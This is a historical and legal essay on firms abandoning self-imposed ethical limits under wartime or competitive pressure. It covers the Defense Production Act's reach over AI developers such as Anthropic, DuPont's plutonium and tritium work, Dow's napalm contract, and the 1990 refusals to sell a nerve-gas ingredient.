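# When companies drop their own ethical limits under war or rivalry

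## What a self-imposed limit is, and how it comes under pressure

Some companies refuse to make, sell or allow things that the law permits. A chemical firm may decline to supply a weapons plant, and a software firm may forbid customers to use its program for surveillance. Whether companies will keep such limits under pressure from a war, a contest between great powers or a less scrupulous competitor is now a practical question for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them have published their own limits, and firms in older industries have faced the same pressures since the 1930s.

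A self-imposed limit is a restriction that a firm places on its own products, customers or conduct without being legally required to. If the firm says it will not cross the limit whatever the consequences, the limit is a red line. Restrictions required by law do not count, such as leaving a banned substance out of paint or turning away foreign buyers under an export control, where the state has decided who may have the technology.

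A decision not to bid for a contract is voluntary, like a self-imposed limit, but it doesn't commit the firm to anything. The firm may have lacked staff or expected a thin margin, and it can bid next year. The refusal becomes a limit when the firm gives a reason that would also rule out similar contracts in future. *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), a short history by the lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan, describes how Google turned down a contract and set a limit in 2018. The company declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage, and it published principles against building AI for weapons that also covered future contracts.

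### Why firms set limits, and in what form

Most limits have more than one motive. An owner may think a use of the product is wrong. Employees may refuse to work on it. Thousands of Google's staff signed a petition against Maven, and a dozen resigned. Managers may fear damage to the company's reputation or lawsuits from people the product injures. An industry may also restrain itself in the hope that legislators won't regulate it. Apple also gave an engineering reason in 2016, when it refused to write software that would bypass the encryption on a phone used in the San Bernardino shooting. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued that nobody could reliably contain such a tool once it existed.

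A company's motive for setting a limit suggests what might undo it. A limit that rests on an owner's scruples can end when the owner leaves. Staff have less sway when jobs are scarce. In wartime, concern for reputation may become a reason to drop the limit, since the public can blame a company for refusing to supply an army as easily as for supplying one. A limit that rests on fear of lawsuits can be undone by legal cover, meaning an official assurance, indemnity or immunity that protects a firm from lawsuits or prosecution if it complies. A firm that restrains itself to keep regulators away has less reason to do so once the government is the customer asking for the product.

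Limits also differ in how easily a firm can abandon them. A board can rewrite a private policy without anyone outside noticing. A public pledge is harder to give up, because customers, staff and journalists can compare the old wording with the new. If a buyer breaks a contract term, the firm can go to court, but the buyer can press for different wording at renewal. Terms of service apply to every customer, though firms commonly keep the right to amend them. Some firms also build the limit into the product. An AI developer, for example, can train a model to refuse certain requests, and removing the refusal then takes engineering work as well as new wording.

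### Three kinds of pressure

The mildest pressure is a government request, which the firm is legally free to refuse. The request may come with an appeal to patriotism, an offer of legal cover or the prospect of a large contract. Officials can also write it into the contract. An "all lawful uses" clause lets the government use a product for anything the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. A firm that refuses may then lose much more than the sale. The US government can designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts the firm out of defence contracts.

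A competitor's willingness to comply can increase or relieve the pressure on a firm's limit. A firm that refuses a request its competitors have accepted is a holdout, and another firm able to provide what the holdout withholds is a substitute supplier. If the buyer turns to a substitute, the holdout loses the business and the buyer still gets the product, which makes the refusal look futile to shareholders and sometimes to the people who favoured it. But a substitute can also remove the buyer's reason to press the holdout. After Apple refused to help with the San Bernardino phone, the FBI bought a tool from a third party. It no longer needed Apple's help and dropped its case before a court could rule, so Apple kept its limit.

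Competition can lead a company to weaken its own limit even when no government is involved. If careful testing delays a product by six months, a rival that skips the testing may take the market in the meantime. For this reason, some AI safety policies include a rival clause, which lets a developer relax its commitments if competitors do not match them.

Legal compulsion is another source of pressure, and it can fall on a whole industry or on one firm. The Clinton administration intended the industry-wide kind in 1993 when it proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for telecommunications equipment with built-in access for federal agencies. Companies and civil liberties groups fought the plan, an AT&T researcher found a flaw in the access mechanism, and by 1996 the initiative had effectively ended. The order against Apple applied to a single firm and rested on the All Writs Act, an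 old statute that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Lee and colleagues read the two episodes as signs of practical limits on the government's ability to dictate a product's security design. That reading is fair but limited, because the government gave up both times without a final ruling that would have established what it could force companies to do.

### How the Defense Production Act works

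The US government's strongest tool for compelling companies is the Defense Production Act, a law passed in 1950, during the Korean War, that lets it require firms to accept and prioritise defence orders. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three remaining parts: Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III covers loans, purchases and other incentives, and Title VII contains definitions and general provisions. Title I poses the greatest threat to a firm with a self-imposed limit.

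The usual procedure starts when a contracting officer sends the firm a "rated order", which carries a priority rating, exact quantities and delivery dates, a statement naming the governing regulation, and a signature. According to the guide for contractors from FEMA, the US disaster agency, a business must accept the order if it normally sells the item and can meet the delivery terms. It must delay other customers' orders where necessary and place rated orders with its own suppliers, so that the priority extends down the supply chain. The firm may not charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order, or impose different terms.

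Wilfully refusing the order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A firm that complies is not liable for any resulting damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

A firm can refuse some rated orders. It must reject an order that it cannot deliver on time, and offer the earliest date it can manage. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) also allows rejection in other cases, two of which are relevant to ethical limits. A firm may refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and it may refuse an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It must not discriminate among customers when it does so. Under that wording, a restriction that every customer has signed seems easier to defend than one written for the military alone. But both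 exemptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the Commerce Department can remove them.

Title I also gives the president a broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he or she thinks necessary for national defence. A firm must accept every allocation order, and the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order* rules out special prices or terms for these orders too. The government used the allocation power in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. It has hardly used the power since, though two administrations used Title I's wider powers to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

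How far a government could use its legal powers against a company's ethical limit depends on what it demands. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats the power to demand priority access to a firm's standard product as well established. An order to sell on different terms is open to dispute, and an order to make a different product is even more doubtful.

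Nothing in the statute clearly obliges a firm to make something it does not already make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein cites, found that FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security read it broadly, as letting the government force a firm to accept contracts outside its ordinary line of business. Baker thinks Congress would have had to state such a power plainly, and it did not. The broad reading is also hard to reconcile with FEMA's own guide, which ties mandatory acceptance to what the business normally sells.

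It is also unclear what counts as a different product. Suppose a developer sells an AI model on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, and the government orders the model without the condition. The government can argue that the model is the same and only the contract has changed. The developer can answer that the restriction is part of what it sells, and that it offers no unrestricted version. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI does not think either argument is sure to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, expects the government would lose. He told Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, that nobody has ever used the law to make a company produce something it considers unsafe, or to dictate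 a company's terms of service.

An order to retrain the model so that it no longer refuses certain tasks looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could still argue from the text of the Defense Production Act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. But courts have grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers from ambiguous wording. A developer could also argue that training choices are a form of speech, which would raise an unsettled constitutional question. The closest precedent is again one of the Apple phone cases, in which a magistrate judge in New York turned the government down, reasoning that Congress had chosen not to grant the power. But the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly grants a power to compel, whereas the All Writs Act invoked against Apple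 only fills gaps in procedure.

A company can take only limited comfort from these doubts. Rozenshtein expects a firm to comply under protest and ask a court for a restraining order, because refusal is a crime. Officials may not even need to issue an order. Baker observes that the mere availability of a power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation. US officials threatened to use the Act against makers of a nerve-gas ingredient in 1990 and against Anthropic in 2026. Lawfare reported that they apparently dropped the threat against Anthropic within days in favour of a supply-chain-risk designation.

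Congress has to keep renewing the Act, which lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the autumn of 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The current extension runs to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would renew the Act for five years and confine the priority power to declared emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That would limit threats to use the Act, although a president who can declare an emergency would keep most of the power.

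### Five outcomes

A limit under pressure can end in one of five ways. The examples in the table are about an invented firm that makes small drones and has promised never to sell them for use as weapons.

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The firm keeps the limit as stated | An army asks for an armed version, and the firm refuses and loses the order |
| Narrowed | The firm keeps the limit for fewer uses | The firm now bars only drones that choose targets without a human |
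| Moved | The firm keeps the limit for one product while another serves the barred use | The small drone stays unarmed, and the firm launches a larger model for armies |
| Dropped | The firm gives the limit up | The firm deletes the promise and takes the order |
| Overridden | The state or a new owner removes the limit | An arms manufacturer buys the firm and cancels the promise |

Erosion is any outcome that leaves a limit weaker than it was when the firm stated it. Whether a limit counts as eroded depends on the date of the assessment, because a firm can keep a limit for a decade and then weaken or drop it within a week.

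### How the cases were chosen

The cases come from the chemical, aerospace, telecommunications and computing industries and run from the 1930s to December 2026. In each, a war, a great-power rivalry or a competitor put pressure on a firm's limits, and enough records survive to establish what the firm did. Most of the firms are American, so American law features heavily.

Relying on documented cases biases the sample. When a firm quietly complies with a request, neither the firm nor the officials have much reason to tell anyone, and secrecy rules may forbid them to. Quiet refusals are just as easily lost, because the official simply goes to another supplier. The documented cases are mostly public disputes, along with secret arrangements that an investigation or a leak later exposed. Nobody knows how many cases of quiet compliance or refusal are missing, so the share of documented limits that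 held is a poor guide to how often limits hold in general, though the cases are better evidence of how limits give way.

An untested limit doesn't show whether a company would keep it under pressure. If the drone maker keeps its promise for twenty years because no army ever wanted its drones, it has given up no sales to do so, and its record would look the same even if it would have broken the promise at the first request.

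## DuPont and nuclear weapons, 1942 to 1950

DuPont, a chemical company based in Wilmington, Delaware, built the reactors that made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. It left nuclear weapons work in 1946 and returned in 1950 to make material for hydrogen bombs. Its managers said both times that they had not wanted the job, and much of their reluctance went back to the First World War.

### The "merchants of death" charge

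DuPont began making gunpowder in 1802 and supplied about 40 per cent of the gunpowder the Allies used in the First World War. A 1934 Time article, *The Congress Men of Arms*, put the company's wartime profit at $250 million. By then many Americans believed that arms makers and bankers had drawn the country into the war for money. *Merchants of Death*, a bestseller that year, noted that DuPont's shares had risen from $20 to $1,000 by the armistice (reprinted in CFR Education's *Primary Sources from the Interwar Neutrality Debate*).

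In September 1934 a Senate committee under Gerald Nye of North Dakota opened hearings on the munitions industry. Three du Pont brothers and a cousin testified, and had to defend a wartime contract for a plant at Old Hickory, Tennessee, and the firm's links with foreign chemical companies. The committee questioned nearly 200 witnesses before it finished in February 1936, according to the Boston Public Library. Nobody produced hard evidence for Nye's charges, according to Hagley's *Nye Committee munitions investigations photographs*, but the "merchant of death" label stuck to DuPont.

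The U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936) listed DuPont among the military suppliers that mainly made civilian goods. Such a firm could easily lose more from a bad reputation than it earned from munitions, and DuPont's managers were already acting on that fear before the committee's hearings began. In May 1934 they broke off talks with European gunpowder makers because a formal agreement would bring "the loudest and most violent criticism", according to the historian Matthew Coulter, quoted in The American Conservative's *Merchants of Death*. DuPont continued its military work, however, and much of the company worked on war orders during the Second World War.

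### The autumn of 1942

In August and September 1942 the US Army borrowed some DuPont chemical engineers for work at the University of Chicago, saying only that it was of great military importance. The work was part of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. Leslie Groves, the army engineer who took charge of the programme that September, doubted that the engineering firm already working on it could build the reactors. According to *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011), DuPont appealed to him because it had strong research laboratories and because it designed, built and ran its own plants, which made the work easier to keep secret.

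On 3 October DuPont agreed to help design a chemical separation plant without knowing its purpose. It learned this in November, when the government asked whether plutonium could be produced on a large scale. DuPont's staff spent three days in Chicago and reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal obstacle. The government then asked the company to take on production. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an account of the project that the government, the university and DuPont all approved, gives this sequence of events.

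DuPont's managers had several reasons to refuse. The company knew chemistry well but knew nothing about nuclear physics, and nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction. Even by September 1943, researchers had made only about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, while the planned plant was supposed to produce about a pound a day. DuPont would have to design the plant without the usual series of pilot plants. Johnston describes how DuPont's engineers were alarmed by the Chicago scientists' plans, such as rotating the operators so that none of them absorbed too much radiation.

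A reactor accident could also have been enormous. The partners eventually chose a design in which each reactor held about 200 tons of uranium and 1,500 tons of graphite and needed some 30,000 gallons of cooling water a minute. If the water stopped for a few seconds and the safety devices failed, the reactor might explode or catch fire and send a radioactive cloud over the surrounding country. Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, later called the conceivable losses "appalling—cataclysmic", in a recollection quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. He also remembered the old accusation that DuPont had stirred up war for profit. He thought it baseless but expected that the company could face it again.

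Before answering, DuPont suggested that the government compare plutonium with two other ways of making bomb material. The government set up a committee of five, three of them on loan from DuPont. On 2 December, Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont chemical engineer, watched Enrico Fermi's team start the first controlled chain reaction in Chicago. After the committee reported, the government asked again. DuPont repeated that it was reluctant, but the government insisted.

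By then Groves had appealed to the company's patriotism, saying that the bomb could affect the outcome of the war and that President Roosevelt wanted the work to go ahead. Officials added that Germany and its allies appeared to be working on the same material, and that the only defence against it was to have it too. "With that assurance from the President," Greenewalt recalled, accepting became a patriotic duty. DuPont signed a letter contract on 21 December.

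### The terms

The government paid all of DuPont's costs, including a share of its overheads, plus a fee of one dollar on a project that eventually cost about half a billion. The government got any patents. DuPont could pay its staff at company rates, which were often twice what the government or a university paid for similar work. It could leave the project nine months after the war ended. The government also accepted legal responsibility for deaths, injuries and damage, reasoning that a company working only for the war effort should not have to risk its own resources.

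These terms met most of DuPont's objections. The one-dollar fee countered the charge of profiteering, and the indemnity removed the company's financial risk from a catastrophe. The managers sent Groves corrections to his draft history of the project so that the official record would show that they had not sought the work or done it for profit.

These objections were about danger, competence and reputation, not the bomb itself. In the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, DuPont declined to give any opinion on what plutonium could do as a weapon, and its responsibility ended when it delivered the material at the plant. The government could meet DuPont's concerns in a contract, with an indemnity and a smaller fee. Those terms would not have satisfied a company that thought nobody should build an atomic bomb.

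According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, DuPont vowed to stay out of the bomb business after the war.

### Leaving Hanford

DuPont built three reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and ran them through the end of the war. Groves then tried to persuade Carpenter to stay, appealing again to national welfare and defence. The secretary of war, Robert Patterson, warned that losing DuPont would greatly harm the project. Carpenter refused, agreeing only to a short extension while Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons production. DuPont had left by 1 September 1946.

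Herbert Anderson, a physicist on Fermi's team, recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Meet DuPont* that he told Greenewalt he bet DuPont would go into nuclear energy after the war. The company instead gave up a field in which it had more industrial experience than anyone else, against the wishes of the officials who had persuaded it in 1942.

But DuPont refused at a good moment, because the fighting was over and Groves had a replacement in General Electric, which was interested in the commercial future of atomic energy. General Electric also hesitated, and asked for similar protection against liability before agreeing. The reactors kept running after DuPont left, so Carpenter never had to choose between keeping his company's vow and maintaining the country's supply of plutonium.

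### The return in 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. In January 1950 President Truman ordered work to continue on all kinds of nuclear weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its power from fusing hydrogen atoms. Early estimates suggested that the bomb would need large amounts of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that reactors can make. Hanford could produce tritium only by making less plutonium, so the Atomic Energy Commission decided to build new reactors elsewhere and chose DuPont for the job without much debate.

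*Savannah River Site Cold War*, a history by the consultancy New South Associates, dates the commission's first formal visit to Greenewalt, by then DuPont's president, to May 1950. The request followed on 8 June. The Korean War began on 25 June, too late to have prompted the request, but DuPont was still considering its answer, and the war must have made a refusal harder. That autumn the commission expanded the project from two reactors to five.

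Greenewalt wanted full responsibility for designing, building and initially operating the reactors, and time to study the plans. He also wanted Truman himself to make the request in writing, because he hoped to prevent another "merchants of death" campaign. Truman's brief letter is dated 25 July, and DuPont's executive committee accepted the next day. The government could not have used the Defense Production Act to compel the company to accept, because the Act did not become law until that September. DuPont later reproduced the letter, including Truman's signature, in publicity material and in papers for Congress. In the same period, telegraph companies sought assurances in the president's name for a separate secret programme.

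The project drew the attention Greenewalt had expected. According to Atomic Energy Commission minutes from August 1950, the *Chicago Herald American* ran a front-page story reporting that DuPont was to build the hydrogen bomb. The company was going to make materials for the bomb and leave the weapon to others, but few newspaper readers were likely to care about the difference. The commission approved a press release while officials were still working out the contract.

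On 18 October Greenewalt wrote to the company's 122,000 shareholders. Time reported that he "flatly said" DuPont had not wanted the job and had taken it only after the highest government sources assured it that the project was vital. Time gave another reason for the company's reluctance. The government had filed three antitrust suits to break DuPont up, and a huge new federal project could give its opponents more arguments against it.

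The terms were much like those of 1942: the government paid all costs and received the patents, and DuPont had no liability for lawsuits and took a one-dollar fee. In his annual report for 1950, summarised in the company's magazine (DuPont, 1951), Greenewalt said that DuPont itself had asked for the one-dollar fee. He said management accepted its duty to earn profits on the company's operations but felt a normal fee would be inappropriate for this work. He also noted growing defence orders for DuPont's ordinary products, but did not mention forgoing normal profits on those.

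The new plant, on the Savannah River in South Carolina, made most of the tritium and much of the plutonium for American weapons from 1953 to 1988. DuPont and the government renewed the contract every five years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988), and the company ran the plant until Westinghouse took over on 31 March 1989. DuPont had given up its profit on the work but had never agreed to bear the costs, and as it prepared to leave, it insisted that the government cover roughly $75 million in severance pay, an average of about $11,500 for each of 6,500 employees.

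### Did DuPont drop a limit?

On the simplest reading, DuPont abandoned its own limit. The company had vowed to stay out of the bomb business, but within four years of leaving Hanford it agreed to make material for a far more powerful bomb.

A defender of DuPont could reply that the vow was only a statement of intent. The wartime contract allowed the company to leave but did not require it to stay away. Businesses often announce that they are leaving a field and later return, usually without being accused of breaking a promise. The strength of this defense depends partly on how firmly DuPont worded the vow, and the history that reports it gives only a paraphrase.

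DuPont's behaviour suggests that its vow was a self-imposed limit, which is more than a plan. Its managers feared being seen as war profiteers, which was a reason to avoid any later weapons contract as well as the one at Hanford. Carpenter also held to the decision when Groves and Patterson pressed him to change it. The vow was hardly a red line, though, since DuPont never said it would refuse under all circumstances. The company kept the vow in 1946 and dropped it in 1950.

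DuPont took a fee of one dollar on both contracts, but this refusal to profit was a separate limit from the vow, which it did not keep. The company had been refusing a profit since 1942, four years before it left Hanford, so the fee cannot be what remained of the vow after 1950. The fee was still more than a gesture. A contractor that earns nothing from each extra reactor has less reason to lobby for more of them, and this was close to what the critics of the 1930s had wanted from arms makers.

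Refusing the profit also made it easier for DuPont to accept the work, because once it could show that it gained nothing, it had lost one of its main reasons to say no. The arrangement did nothing to address objections to the hydrogen bomb itself, since the reactors made as much tritium for a dollar as they would have for a normal fee.

### The case for accepting

DuPont's 1942 decision is the easier one to defend. The country was at war, and its government believed that Nazi Germany might get the bomb first. Germany turned out to be far from having one, but DuPont's managers could not have known that. The project was going ahead with or without DuPont, so a refusal would probably have left dangerous reactors to a less capable builder. The company's caution also had practical value. The 1943 plans called for about 1,500 fuel tubes in each reactor, but the first one at Hanford had 2,004, which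 left room for more uranium. When that reactor started up, by-products of the reaction began to shut it down, a problem the partners had foreseen as possible, and DuPont and the Chicago scientists overcame it.

In 1950 many officials feared that Korea was the start of a third world war, though the United States was not fighting the Soviet Union directly. An elected president had asked for the plant and sought the money from Congress. DuPont could also reasonably think it would run the reactors more safely than anyone else, since General Electric, the obvious alternative, had struggled to satisfy the commission at Hanford. But a refusal by DuPont would have mattered more in 1950 than in 1946, because the government had no equally good substitute. The need for more weapons was also debatable. Groves himself had wondered in 1947 whether the military needed so many atomic bombs.

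Neither argument justifies staying until 1989. By 1952 the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, expected the country to have more plutonium than it could use by the mid or late 1960s, and he was right. Some reactor still had to make tritium, because about 5 per cent of any stock decays each year. That was a reason to keep the plant open, but DuPont did not have to run it. The managers could have left at any of the five-year renewals, as they had left Hanford.

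## Chemical makers: Dow's napalm and the nerve-gas ingredient

DuPont had vowed to stay out of the bomb business before the government asked it to return in 1950. The Dow Chemical Company had made no such promise when the government asked it to bid for a napalm contract in 1965, and it refused to make one during the protests that followed. Two other chemical firms, Occidental Chemical and Mobay, had policies against contributing to chemical weapons. In 1990 they refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve gas, and the Pentagon threatened to force them to sell it.

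### Dow's contract

Napalm is essentially jellied petrol that inflicts horrific burns. US forces first used it against Japan in the Second World War. By 1965 the Air Force had a new version containing a large share of polystyrene, a common plastic. Dow was a leading producer of polystyrene, so the government invited it to bid.

Several firms made napalm at first. Hay (2011), in *Dow Chemical vs. ‘Coercive Utopians’*, ranks Dow as the second-biggest contractor in 1966, behind United Technology Center, which had a plant in Redwood City, California. Protesters campaigned against that plant too, and petitioned for a local vote to bar it. According to Hay, the other manufacturers then gave up napalm in response to anti-war protests, which left Dow as the only producer. She doesn't say how they explained the decision, so they may have adopted ethical limits or simply stopped making a troublesome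 product.

Dow's president, Doan, defended the napalm contract in *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*, published in the company's magazine in 1967. He wrote that napalm had brought in about $5 million in 1966, less than half of one per cent of Dow's sales and an even smaller share of its profits. He expected its share of sales to fall by about half in 1967. All of Dow's government business came to less than 5 per cent of sales. The company made more than 800 products, including measles vaccine and brake fluid.

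Dow earned so little from napalm that profit is a poor explanation for its persistence, and it could have stopped production without losing much income. DuPont had answered the charge of war profiteering by taking a one-dollar fee, whereas Dow took its ordinary profit and pointed out how small it was.

### The protests

The first demonstrators marched outside Dow's New York offices and urged shoppers to boycott Saran Wrap, its plastic film. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*, Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing group, opened its campaign with a rally on 8 August 1966. Campus protests began that autumn. In January 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* published colour photographs of Vietnamese people mutilated by napalm, and the campaign spread.

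Students mostly protested against Dow's job recruiters. The military and the CIA had moved their recruiting off campus, but Dow, confident of its ethical position, kept recruiting on campus. At Harvard, protesters blockaded a recruiter in an office for seven hours. Recruiters at Los Angeles State College escaped through a back window and fought their way to their car. In October 1967, police broke up a sit-in at the University of Wisconsin in Madison with clubs and tear gas. Hay counts 65 people injured, while the database lists 85.

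The choice of target was shrewd, because Dow needed graduates much more than it needed the napalm contract. It planned to visit 330 colleges that school year and hold more than 11,000 interviews. Chemical engineers were especially scarce. Dow said that in one recent year, fewer than 2,400 new ones had been available for hire nationwide.

Yet the protests did little measurable damage. Doan could find no effect on sales, and Dow was holding more job interviews than the year before, though some shareholders had sold their stock. Doan worried more about the long run, because talented people might avoid Dow without telling it why, and many Americans now thought of it only as the company that made napalm. In November 1967, Dow's chairman, Carl Gerstacker, admitted that the protests had hurt the company, which had spent much time dealing with them.

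### The board's decision and its reasons

Dow's directors reconsidered the contract when the protests began. Doan wrote that they discussed the charges against Dow at length and concluded that they had no choice but to continue. In May 1968 the directors heard a lecture on what napalm did to people, arranged by the National Committee of Clergy and Laymen Concerned about Vietnam and the Student Peace Union. Some of the students thought persuasion was a waste of time and wanted more civil disobedience. The board voted to renew the contract.

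Dow's public reasons changed as the protests grew. In its first statement, in 1966, the company described itself as a supplier to the Defense Department and "not a policy maker". Good citizenship, on this view, meant providing what the government and the military thought they needed. By 1967 this had become hard to defend, because critics were comparing Dow to the German industrialists who told the Nuremberg tribunals that they had only followed orders. Doan replied that Dow had made a moral judgement, having considered the government's long-range goals and supported them. He also rejected the comparison with Nazi Germany, arguing that the American government still represented and answered to its people.

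This was a better defence than the first one, but it addressed only part of the complaint. Many protesters considered napalm itself immoral and accused the US military of using it indiscriminately against civilians. A company can support its government's aims in a war and still refuse to make one of the weapons.

Doan relied on napalm's buyers and users for his claims about the weapon itself. He quoted a letter from the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, who denied that the military used napalm indiscriminately and cited the country's top general, who considered it a military necessity. Doan also quoted an infantry captain who wrote that napalm had saved countless American lives, and a Medal of Honor winner who said the infantry was thankful for it. The soldiers were well placed to judge whether napalm protected them, but less so to say how many civilians it burned, and McNamara was not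 a neutral source. Doan gave no sign that Dow had done its own investigation.

The argument from democracy is harder to answer. It holds that the elected government fighting the war should decide which weapons the military gets, rather than Dow's unelected directors. If each manufacturer could veto a weapon, soldiers' lives might depend on the opinions of a few executives. The argument became stronger once the other producers had stopped, because a refusal by Dow would then have cut off the military's supply, at least until another firm could start up. But the other producers had refused without obvious damage to democracy. The government still had napalm, and it could have looked for a new supplier if Dow had stopped too.

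Doan accepted that history might prove the company wrong, and said it was willing to be judged for its choice.

### A limit that Dow never adopted

Dow never set itself a limit on napalm. Its critics wanted it to adopt one, and it declined. Counting Dow among the companies that dropped their own limits would overstate how often companies break such promises.

Doan gave a reason to accept future contracts of the same kind, which is close to the opposite of setting a limit. He wrote that as long as the United States was sending men to war, it was "unthinkable" that Dow would not supply the materials they needed. Dow also made 2,4,5-T, one of the two herbicides in Agent Orange, which US forces sprayed over the Vietnamese countryside.

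Doan allowed one exception. Dow would stop supporting the government if despotic leaders tried to turn the country away from its historic purposes. He thought this highly improbable, and expected it only if anarchy first prevented democracy from working. The exception is too vague to count as a limit, because Doan named no product Dow would withhold and no order it would refuse, and he left the company to decide when a leader had become a despot.

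In June 1969 Dow lost its bid to continue making napalm for the government, and it stopped production. According to the database, it is unclear whether the stigma of the protests contributed to the loss. There is no evidence here that Dow deliberately bid too high so that it could leave the business quietly. Its leaders had not changed their public position, and the company afterwards boasted of having resisted the protesters. Students continued to target Dow over its other military products.

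The protests appear to have influenced Dow's competitors, who may have cared less about the contract or had less confidence in their reasons for keeping it. But the same pressure led Dow's directors to work out a public justification. Once Doan had published it, giving up the contract would have looked like an admission of guilt.

### The Army's binary shell

Thionyl chloride is an ordinary industrial chemical used to make pesticides and plastics. The Army wanted it for a new artillery shell. The United States had resumed making chemical weapons in 1987 after an 18-year halt. The new weapons were "binary", meaning each contained two chemicals that formed a poison only when mixed.

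*Chemical Weapons* (1990), a General Accounting Office audit for Congress, describes how the M687 shell worked. The shell was 155 millimetres across and fitted the Army's most common howitzer. It held two sealed steel canisters. The front one contained a compound called DF, and the rear one contained isopropyl alcohol and an amine. Firing the shell burst thin discs between the canisters, and the chemicals mixed and reacted in flight to produce sarin, a lethal nerve agent. For safety, the Army kept the DF canisters at a different site from the shells, and soldiers would have put the two together only when preparing to fire.

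At Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, the Army needed thionyl chloride to make a chemical called DC, which it then turned into DF. The thionyl chloride itself never went into the shell, so a supplier was several steps away from the finished weapon, as DuPont had been with the hydrogen bomb.

### The refusal

The Army had been using thionyl chloride that it had acquired since the 1950s. That supply ran out in January 1990, according to Newsweek's *Defense* (1990), and production at Pine Bluff stopped. The Army needed 160,000 pounds by 2 June to stay on schedule.

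Occidental Chemical, a subsidiary of the oil company Occidental Petroleum, and Mobay, the Pittsburgh subsidiary of the West German firm Bayer, both refused to sell the nerve-gas ingredient. Each told the Pentagon that company policy ruled out sales that would contribute to chemical weapons. A Mobay spokesman, Gerd Wilcke, told Time that it was unethical to have a part in "things that could end up in chemical weapons". By that standard, Mobay could not excuse a sale by saying it was supplying only an ingredient.

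In Roanoke Times' *Pentagon Demanding Chemical* (1990), defense officials described the two companies as the only commercial producers in the United States. Newsweek more cautiously called them the only American firms that made the chemical in such quantity. An Associated Press report the same day, Roanoke Times' *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990), quoted Pentagon spokesman Bob Hall as saying that other companies could be sources. He would not name them or say whether they could deliver.

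The online copy of Newsweek's article gives the funding at risk as "547 million", in which the 5 is almost certainly a misread dollar sign. The correct figure is $47 million, which GAO reported Congress had appropriated for the shells in fiscal year 1990. GAO put the total for the five years from 1986 at only $224.2 million.

On 27 March the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering forcing the two companies to sell under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill defence orders. The Commerce Department, which would have had to enforce the order, said the matter was under review.

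The companies would have had a weak case in court. The Army wanted a standard product that both firms sold every day, and priority access to standard products is the best-established use of the Act. Under today's rules, they could have argued that their regular terms of sale ruled out selling the chemical to anyone who wanted it for weapons, but Commerce can set that exemption aside. An indemnity like the one DuPont received in 1942 would not have solved the Pentagon's problem, because neither company had cited liability as a reason for refusing.

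### Why the companies could refuse

Part of the answer is that both companies refused, which left the Army with no obvious substitute supplier in the United States. If Mobay had agreed, the Army would have had its chemical, and Occidental would have gained only a clear conscience from refusing.

In September 1989, at a conference in Canberra, representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers also promised to help bring about a global ban on chemical weapons. *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that their statement expressed "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare" and supported destroying all existing stockpiles and the plants that made them. An American executive who sold thionyl chloride to the Army six months later would have had to explain how the sale fitted with the industry's pledge.

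The pledge backed a treaty that governments had not yet finished, and nothing in the newspaper's account suggests that the companies promised to refuse orders from their own governments in the meantime. Iranian and Iraqi producers also joined, though each country was accused of gassing the other's troops, so signing proved little about a firm's conduct. It is also unclear whether Occidental and Mobay adopted their policies before or after Canberra. The pledge probably made their refusal easier to defend, but may not have caused it.

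The Bush administration's own export policy gave the companies another argument. In late 1989 the administration prohibited American firms from selling the ingredients of chemical weapons to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, and urged other industrial countries to adopt similar controls. It had also pressed a German and an Indian firm to abandon a sale to Iran of 257 tons of thionyl chloride, more than three times the amount the Army now wanted. The companies applied the same reasoning to the Army's request. Officials replied that the United States needed a stockpile to deter other countries until a worldwide treaty took effect. Their argument is coherent, but Dante Fascell, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought it put the country in a difficult position when it lectured other countries.

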